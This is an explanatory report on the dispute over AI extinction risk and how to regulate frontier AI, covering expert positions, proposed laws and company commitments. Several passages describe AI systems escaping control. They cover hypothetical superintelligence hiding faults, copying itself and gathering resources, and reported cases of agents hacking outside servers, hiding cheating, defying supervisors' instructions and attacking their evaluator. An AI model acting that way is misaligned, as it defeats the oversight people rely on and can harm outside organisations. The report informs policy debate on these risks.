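# AI Extinction Risk and Regulation: The Expert Dispute over Precaution and Innovation

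## What the dispute is about and how it reached its present form

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Researchers, company heads, investors and governments disagree about how large that chance is and whether it justifies regulating the companies that build AI. People who want rules tend to argue from some form of the precautionary principle, which allows or requires action against a serious harm before anyone has proven it. Their opponents lean towards permissionless innovation, the view that new technology should go ahead by default and that society should deal with harms as they appear. They argue that rules against a disaster nobody has seen would mean fewer new medicines, less growth and perhaps the loss of the American lead over China.

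Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many surveys combine human extinction in a single question with permanent and severe disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide anything that matters. The combined figure will be at least as high as a figure for extinction alone, so the two are not interchangeable.

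### How AI could cause extinction

Veiga (2026), in the Associated Press (AP) article *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, described two groups of feared scenarios: those in which AI escapes human control, and those in which people who want to do enormous harm use it.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. They train the model by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on some measure, and it can score well for reasons they never intended. In a weak model this is a nuisance, because somebody notices and retrains it. The worry is that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might have a goal slightly different from the one its makers wanted. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the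 system off and it has money, computers and influence. The system would therefore have reason to hide the fault, copy itself out of its owners' reach and gather resources, and it would be better at all of this than the people trying to stop it. It could then kill people because they are in the way, or as a by-product of pursuing its goal. The routes Veiga lists include a lethal pathogen, governments manipulated into conflict, and the breakdown of food and energy networks.

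Rapid AI progress makes this worse. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. If this loop runs quickly, developers may have very little time between a system too weak to be dangerous and one too strong to correct. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the loop has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he dated a sharp acceleration to the summer of 2026.

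The early steps of the argument, in which a system pursues its task by means its developers did not want, have occurred in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its models, one of them unreleased, had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Within days Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. These cases are weak evidence for the argument's later steps. Veiga notes that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, and both companies could still step in afterwards. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped to guide, found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. Its contributors called the likelihood,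 nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

An AI that follows instructions can still be dangerous if people misuse it. A terrorist group or rogue state building a weapon could get expertise from a model that would otherwise take a team of trained specialists. The standard example is a disease engineered to spread and kill. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. In June, Amodei had written that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks posed by the newest models. Still, a disease that killed most people would leave survivors, so such an attack could more easily cause mass death than extinction.

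The difference between the two routes matters when drafting laws. Misuse mostly requires access to a model, so a check before release can catch much of it, though it can't prevent the theft of a model. Loss of control could begin inside the company while a model is still in training or testing, as the Hugging Face intrusion did, so a rule that applies only at release would come too late to prevent it.

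### Three questions, and a range of measures

Public argument tends to conflate three questions: whether the risk is real, whether it justifies regulation if it is real, and which regulation it would justify.

The labels "doomer" and "optimist" hide the different ways people combine views on extinction risk and regulation. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has warned about AI for years and wants a slowdown, but he doubts that officials can judge whether a model is fit for release. He would rather have competitors examine one another's models for a week or two, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026). Others doubt that AI threatens extinction but still want regulation. After a March 2023 open letter called for a pause, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that regulators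 should address existing harms by focusing on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

Others agree on the danger and the need for law but disagree about which law. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants one as soon as possible. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so will probably need an international deal. The two disagree about how hard the technical problem is and what China would do, so a better estimate of the probability of extinction would not settle their dispute.

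The available measures run from mild to severe:

- **Disclosure.** Companies publish how they assess dangers and report serious incidents. They may still build and release what they like.
- **Mandatory testing.** Someone examines a model for dangerous abilities, whether the company wants it or not. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for such tests, probably with industry funding, on the model of the authority that polices American stockbrokers.
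- **Power to block a release.** A failed test has consequences. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's public policy chief, asked for a national law of this kind, as reported by Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.
- **Limits on the speed of development.** Companies deliberately slow the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Supporters call this pacing the frontier. In the words of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".
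- **Moratorium.** Developers stop training more capable models, and existing models stay in use.
- **Ban.** The law forbids a whole class of system, with no date on which the prohibition ends. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would do this for superintelligence and pause advanced development as well. Congress has not passed it.

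Several of these need to specify which models a law covers. Lawmakers often do this by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because they can specify that number before anyone knows what the model can do.

All six are *ex ante* rules, which apply before any harm occurs. The alternative is *ex post* liability, under which a company pays for damage after it happens. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, relies partly on this when he argues that AI companies already face "significant liability" and so have every reason to be careful. That argument is serious for a cyberattack or a faulty product but much weaker for extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Even after a smaller catastrophe, a company cannot pay more than it owns.

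The measures also differ greatly in their drawbacks. Disclosure has only minor ones, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can readily support it. A moratorium would mean forgoing whatever the next models would have done for medicine or growth, so it needs a much stronger case.

### From one sentence in 2023 to September 2026

The fear of losing control of intelligent machines predates the AI industry. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned less than a decade later that people might be unable to stop machines from pursuing their own objectives. The fear became a mainstream position in May 2023, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of AI wiping out humanity, as it should with pandemics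 and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Altman and Amodei. The statement proposed no measures, which helps explain why people who later disagreed about everything from audits to bans could sign it, and why it settled only the first of the three questions, and only for those who signed.

The dispute took its present form over a few weeks in September 2026. On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people had seen his posts by the next day, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling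 with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the commercial pressure around it, though he did not call it a sham. It also reports his view that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making models' aims match what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he estimated the chance at above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence.

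News agencies have muddled who these two people were. AP reported on 9 September that Coxon had resigned and that two current Anthropic employees agreed with him. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) also called Hubinger an Anthropic scientist. But AP's explainer of 14 September refers to two former Anthropic safety researchers and credits Coxon with the 10% estimate. If the second researcher is meant to be Hubinger, this looks like a mistake, because the earlier reports agree that he still worked there when he posted, and Reuters quotes the figure from his own post. According to Stanciuc, Coxon worked not on safety but on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

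Politicians responded within days, and their views did not divide along party lines. Sanders promised his bill on 9 September. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to "wake up". Among Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of the House on AI. The European Commission called for global rules. But when President Donald Trump was asked on 10 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any". Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that Trump was worried about losing to China, and that he put the American lead at about a year.

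On Saturday 12 September Amodei published his call to slow down. Altman and Musk agreed the same day, and Hassabis called the direction correct. OpenAI had backed mandatory national safety requirements a few days earlier. But Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown and said each company should handle its own safety. Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, said "we don't need any new laws". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. His reading is close to alleging regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain.

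Trump's own position shifted. On 13 September he played down the need for government checks but accepted that some regulation was necessary. A day later he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and listed AI takeover among the hoaxes, in posts quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). On 29 September he brought the companies to the White House, where six of them signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump also signed it, despite having called the fear of AI takeover a hoax. The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism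 and police yourselves." The companies that asked for binding law have so far only made voluntary commitments to one another.

### What the law already requires

AI developers already have binding legal duties, mostly from outside the US federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027 and will be the first state law to require annual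 independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. For models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations of training compute, companies must also test for dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. The three state laws are therefore at the mild end of the range, while the European law already requires testing.

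### The four positions

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, has called for a moratorium. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society only as fast as institutions change, and would prioritize making society resilient to AI's harms over trying to restrain a hypothetical superintelligence. Musk doesn't fit any position in the table well, because he fears extinction and wants to slow down but distrusts regulators.

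| Position | Holders | Measure favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the training of more capable AI | Tallinn, Lifland, Sanders | Moratorium or pause, with an international deal for Lifland; a ban on superintelligence for Sanders |
| Bind developers with rules while development continues | Amodei, Altman, Hassabis | Mandatory testing and limits on speed; for Anthropic, also power to block unsafe models |
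| Refuse rules based on extinction | Trump, Huang, Zuckerberg | Voluntary commitments, market pressure and existing liability |
| Regulate AI on other grounds | Gebru, Bender, Narayanan, Kapoor | Transparency, accountability for present harms, and resilience |

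## The case for halting the training of more capable AI

In early December 2026, Jaan Tallinn told the BBC why he wants a moratorium on AI training. He expects "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep AI under control, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*. In Tallinn's view, AI now helps to develop its own successors, which makes its abilities grow exponentially, and "that process needs to stop". Under his proposed moratorium, people could keep using existing models. The halt would be temporary, giving governments and researchers time to develop stronger safeguards, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026).

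Tallinn also said that no government has realised what will happen in the next few years if it does nothing. He said the Trump administration took one step in the right direction when it stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. The example fits his position awkwardly because Anthropic had already trained the model, and a moratorium on training would have to take effect much earlier.

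His forecast is conditional on loss of control, and he gave no probability for that condition. Someone could accept the forecast and still think loss of control unlikely, so the case for a moratorium requires further argument.

### The argument, premise by premise

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, made that argument in their September 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They and four co-authors set out much the same reasoning in an essay, *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025). *The Problem* concludes that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods, a condition missing from the book's title.

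The case for a halt begins with the claim that AI progress won't stop at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Go is well suited to AI training because a program can play itself millions of times and every game has a clear winner. Running a company or a war has no such clear measure of success, so AI could take longer to make the same jump there. But the argument depends only on AI passing human ability eventually.

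The next premise is that nobody can reliably give such a system the goals they choose, because training shapes only its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Developers cannot yet read a model's goals from the billions of numbers that make it up. Critics reply that current models mostly do what people ask. That is some evidence against the premise, but a system with other goals would also mostly comply if it were too weak to get its way by other means. The premise also has support inside the industry, as Evan Hubinger showed when he admitted that Anthropic lacked a plan.

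The speed of AI progress is another argument for a halt, because every doubling of speed halves the time people have to notice a fault and fix it. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). The estimate covers only one company and well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that AI can run the whole research process, but it does support Tallinn's description of AI helping to build AI.

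The argument depends most on its last premise. Engineers usually make things safe by learning from failures. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers make the next aircraft safer. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is more like a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair after launch. They argue that developers can test a system safely only while it is too weak to take over, and that if the first system capable of taking over proved unsafe, nobody would survive to correct the mistake. They conclude that developers should stop until they can show that such a system is safe before building it.

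The case for a halt can survive much more doubt than its best-known advocates express. Suppose someone gives each of the four premises an 80% chance of being true and treats them as independent. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, which is well short of the certainty in "everyone dies". Someone who strongly doubts one premise could arrive at a much lower figure. But few people would board an aircraft with a 41% chance of crashing, or even a 4% chance.

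Both sides can cite events from the summer of 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that over a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien's anniversary essay *One Year Closer* (2026) dates the first escapes inside OpenAI to May, about two months before the company told the public. An optimist can answer that the company survived its mistake and learned from it, which contradicts the last premise. But OpenAI could still step in, so the episode doesn't show whether a much stronger system would leave time for a second attempt.

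### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The first well-known call for a halt was much more modest. In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn helped to found, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not quickly agree to pause. No leading lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

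In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement, backed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". The second condition has little to do with safety. Even if every expert thought a superintelligence harmless, people might not want to live alongside it, and the prohibition would then stay.

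The statement calls for a longer halt than the letter does, but a narrower one, since developers could still train anything short of superintelligence. Nobody knows beforehand which training run will produce a superintelligence, so a law has to set its limit at some earlier point. One option is to restrict the hardware. A bill that Sanders's office drafted in March 2026, and explained in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes both the letter and the statement in support of halting the construction of new AI data centres.

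### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced a more direct bill on 3 September 2026, five days before Jacob Coxon's resignation, and introduced it on 23 September. Its definition of superintelligence is wider than the usual one. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary does not specify whether the benchmark is an expert or an average person. If it is an average person, a prosecutor might argue that systems already on sale are superintelligent.

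The Act would also pause work on "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban on superintelligence is permanent, but the pause could in principle end without any progress on the scientific problem, because its end depends on the department's staffing and rules.

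Between the two sits a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and this has drawn the sharpest criticism. The bill lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and one is enough to make a system illegal. They include:

- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- "uplift", meaning real help, in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
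- the ability to deceive humans
- the ability of a system to modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even inside a company. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties would cover recklessness as well as intent.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would criminalise AI that people already use. It cites a press release in which the bill's sponsors say that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. The objection looks correct on the wording that the magazine quotes. The ban on possessing a system with a listed trait doesn't depend on the pause, so Casar's statement that the bill would not pause all AI systems doesn't answer the objection. The ban also goes much further than Tallinn, who would leave current models in use.

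Supporters could answer that the list is working as intended if current systems already show the warning signs. That would be reasonable for a warning list, but it is a poor defence of a criminal statute, because a company needs to know what it may keep running. Congress could fix much of this problem by applying the traits only to models trained after the law takes effect. Even some allies want something milder. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, a term that the present bill uses once and never defines.

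A limit on the computing used for training can miss many models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Dina reported, so a limit at that level would not have covered them. Kaplan was arguing against a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before its later training in skills such as coding. He argued that a cap on loss alone would push labs towards more of that later training, which may be riskier. Any threshold gives developers a reason to improve whatever it leaves out. A complete halt avoids this by stopping both stages of training.

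### Who decides that safety has been shown

Every version of the proposal needs someone to decide when training can start again. The 2025 statement leaves it to scientific consensus but names no body to declare one, and the field is so divided that a modest number of dissenters could keep the prohibition in place for decades. The Act gives the decision to a department, which might yield to pressure from the industry or the next president. Few supporters of a halt would leave the decision to companies. The campaigners Bilge and Miotti (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, cite a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models crossed dangerous thresholds. Shortly before, the company had said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had reached its most dangerous rating for cyber capabilities.

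A deeper problem follows from the argument's own premises. If tests on weak systems reveal little about strong ones, then no experiment that anyone can safely run will show that a superintelligence is safe. Read strictly, the last premise's condition, "until safety is shown", could therefore never be met. Drug regulators also make companies prove safety first, but a drug can be tested on a few dozen volunteers.

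The best reply is that evidence can come from understanding a system as well as from experiments. Engineers trust a new bridge because they understand steel and loads, and researchers might one day understand AI well enough to predict how a larger system will behave. If they could read a model's goals directly, and their predictions kept coming true as models grew, most people would count that as progress towards a proof of safety. But neither the statement nor the Act specifies how much of such evidence would be enough. Supporters could reasonably add that if nobody can describe adequate evidence, developers shouldn't go ahead without it. That is a good reason to be afraid, but it leaves a legislature without a rule for ending the halt.

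### Whether a halt stores up a sudden jump

During a moratorium on training, chipmakers would keep making better chips and researchers would keep having ideas. When the moratorium ended, or somebody broke it, developers could use all these advances at once. AI capabilities might then make one large jump instead of several small ones, leaving less chance to catch problems along the way.

The size of the leap depends on what the halt covers. Suppose, for illustration, that better chips and methods together make a given training run four times cheaper each year. After five years, the same money would buy about 1,000 times as much training. If the halt also stopped research into methods, and chips alone improved by 40% a year, the factor would be about five. Tallinn's version could allow a larger leap because the models he would leave in use are already speeding up AI research, and they would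 help new methods accumulate during the halt.

To close the gap, Yudkowsky and Soares go further in their book, calling for a ban on publishing research into more powerful AI methods and for international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best chips of 2024. The data centre bill addresses the same problem through hardware. A moratorium would also shrink the market for training chips, so chipmakers might invest less in improving them. A leap in capability would also matter less if it came after researchers had learned to control what they build, and supporters want the halt to end only then.

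That last reply assumes that the halt ends on schedule, but governments change and the means of cheating get cheaper. *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, on Calum Chace's blog, argues that large AI projects are detectable today because they need many expensive chips and a lot of power, and that both constraints will weaken. The longer a halt lasts, the more it depends on everyone continuing to obey it as the temptation to cheat grows. This seems a stronger objection to a long halt on training alone than to one that also covers chips and research, but the broader halt requires far more policing.

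### What waiting would cost

Under a moratorium, people would keep the existing models but miss out on whatever better ones would have added, which could be a lot. Casar is excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", and if the next generation of models would have helped to find a cure, some patients will die waiting for it. Supporters answer that a delayed cure still arrives, whereas extinction is final. Economists have tried to quantify this tradeoff. The supporters' answer applies to Tallinn's temporary halt, and to the 2025 statement if its conditions can ever be met. It doesn't apply to the Act's permanent ban, because benefits that only a superintelligence could provide would never arrive unless Congress changed the law.

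A halt might also hurt safety research. Researchers learn about failures by studying the models that have them, and nobody could have used GPT-4 to study a thousand agents conspiring to cheat. During a halt, researchers could not study new failures that appear only in more capable models. But they are a long way from understanding the models they already have, so they would still have plenty to study for some time.

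A halt in the United States alone would also reduce the American lead over China. Casar has acknowledged that people in the tech industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The Act would direct the new department to work with the State Department to pursue such agreements, but the pause would begin before anyone had signed one or worked out how to verify compliance.

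All these drawbacks grow with the length of the halt, and its advocates are vague about how long it would last. Neither Tallinn's proposal, as reported, nor the 2025 statement has an end date. Eli Lifland does give an estimate of many years, but a halt that long would have far greater drawbacks than the six-month one that the labs refused in 2023.

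## The case for binding rules while development continues

Dario Amodei thinks that slowing AI by a year or two, and using the time to make models safer, could greatly reduce the danger while avoiding the drawbacks of a long halt. He expects AI to bring enormous benefits, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI does bring such cures, even a short delay would mean some people die who could have been saved, though fewer than under a much longer halt. His position depends on outside testing and a modest delay being enough.

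### From disclosure to testing

Amodei has changed his mind more about what a law could do than about how dangerous AI is. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that Anthropic already believed in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day threaten humanity. But nobody knew then what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law written at the time might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

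He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. When the company gave itself a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, the ones that mattered little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. Because laws are harder to change than a company's own policy, he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed.

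Anthropic therefore asked only for disclosure. Developers would publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and lawmakers would use what they learned to write better rules later. Anthropic supported the state laws in California, New York and Illinois on these grounds. In January 2026 Amodei warned in an essay that AI might seize power, but the AI regulation he called for still concerned transparency, according to Semafor.

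He changed his mind after Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities had, in his words, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". In June he proposed regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies American aircraft. It has five elements:

- **A compute threshold.** The rules cover models above a set amount of training compute.
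- **Outside tests.** A qualified third party tests each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects.
- **Power to block.** The government can block a model that poses unacceptable risks in these four areas, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
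- **Security.** Companies protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and regularly stage attacks on their own systems to find weak points.
- **Incident reports.** Companies promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

The company's own summary, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds regular published reports on a developer's overall risk.

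By Amodei's earlier standard, the evidence in June justified only part of this. The cyber risk had arrived, but by his account the biological risks and the serious risks from autonomous AI had not. The case for testing in those areas still rested partly on forecasts, which he had previously thought too uncertain a basis for law.

The June proposal was also not designed to address extinction risk. Amodei compared current models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which can kill many people. He wrote that later models might be more like nuclear materials, "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety", and that they might then need more aggressive rules. He didn't want to write those rules yet, but three months later he asked for more than he had in June.

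### Slowing down without stopping

In September Amodei argued for going further because AI was playing a growing role in building its successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in that attack sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that evaluated their performance. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster but nowhere near extinction. He expected the possible damage to keep growing as models improved.

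His answer was to pace the frontier. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
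3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compares studying the models of that period to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study these faults directly. He opposes waiting for the next generation of models, even though they will be more informative still, because they may also be able to do much more harm.

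Amodei disagrees on this point with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who doubt that weak systems reveal much about strong ones. He thinks today's models are similar enough to their successors that studying them for a year or two would help a lot. Neither side can prove its case before the stronger systems exist.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, arguing that the odds depend on how carefully people build it. He still opposed a pause, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

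The speed limit is a compulsory wait before a company can use a new model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. If a model could build its successor instantly, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations of models a year, while a 90-day wait would allow only four. Anthropic's voluntary limit would therefore do little to restrain the fast loop that Amodei fears most. The company's other step is a bigger short-term sacrifice, as it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

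Amodei also wants a federal law to leave other protections in place. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that it should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He would still hold companies that obey the law liable for harms they cause through carelessness.

### Support from researchers outside the companies

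Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Support from people who don't run a frontier company is therefore useful evidence that the argument isn't just commercial.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, have supported binding rules for years. In a 2024 article in *Science*, they and their co-authors asked governments to make developers show that their systems were safe, and to be ready to license or even halt the most capable ones. They also wanted companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In an April 2025 interview with CBS, Hinton said companies should spend a third of their computing power on safety, and complained that they were lobbying for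 less regulation when there was hardly any.

All three also signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, so they don't fit neatly into the middle position. Russell said the statement demanded adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause extinction, and that it was not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. If he is right, how much binding rules differ from a halt depends on how strict the safety test is, because a test that no company can pass amounts to a moratorium. In February 2026 Russell told the news agency AFP that governments were failing in their duty by letting private companies gamble with everyone's lives.

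Bengio has put more effort into the science. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build an AI that explains and predicts without having goals of its own. Such a system might help check other AIs. If it works, slowing down would have a specific benefit, which Amodei thought the 2023 proposals lacked. But nobody has yet shown that it works on frontier models.

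### Three bills in Congress

The US government already stops some releases without a law from Congress. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the Trump administration's framework for frontier models as a de facto licensing system. The administration hadn't published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

Members of Congress have three main proposals for putting such powers into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

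| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides, and on what test | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | No licence needed for release |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | The government must approve each advanced model | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block those that seem unacceptably dangerous | Before internal use and before release |

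The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly the politics has moved. In June, Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, as the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) indicates. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill was still meant to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version drops the override, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

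Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. His bill is the only one of the three that would require a licence for every advanced model, but it would apply at release, which is too late for a model that escapes during testing.

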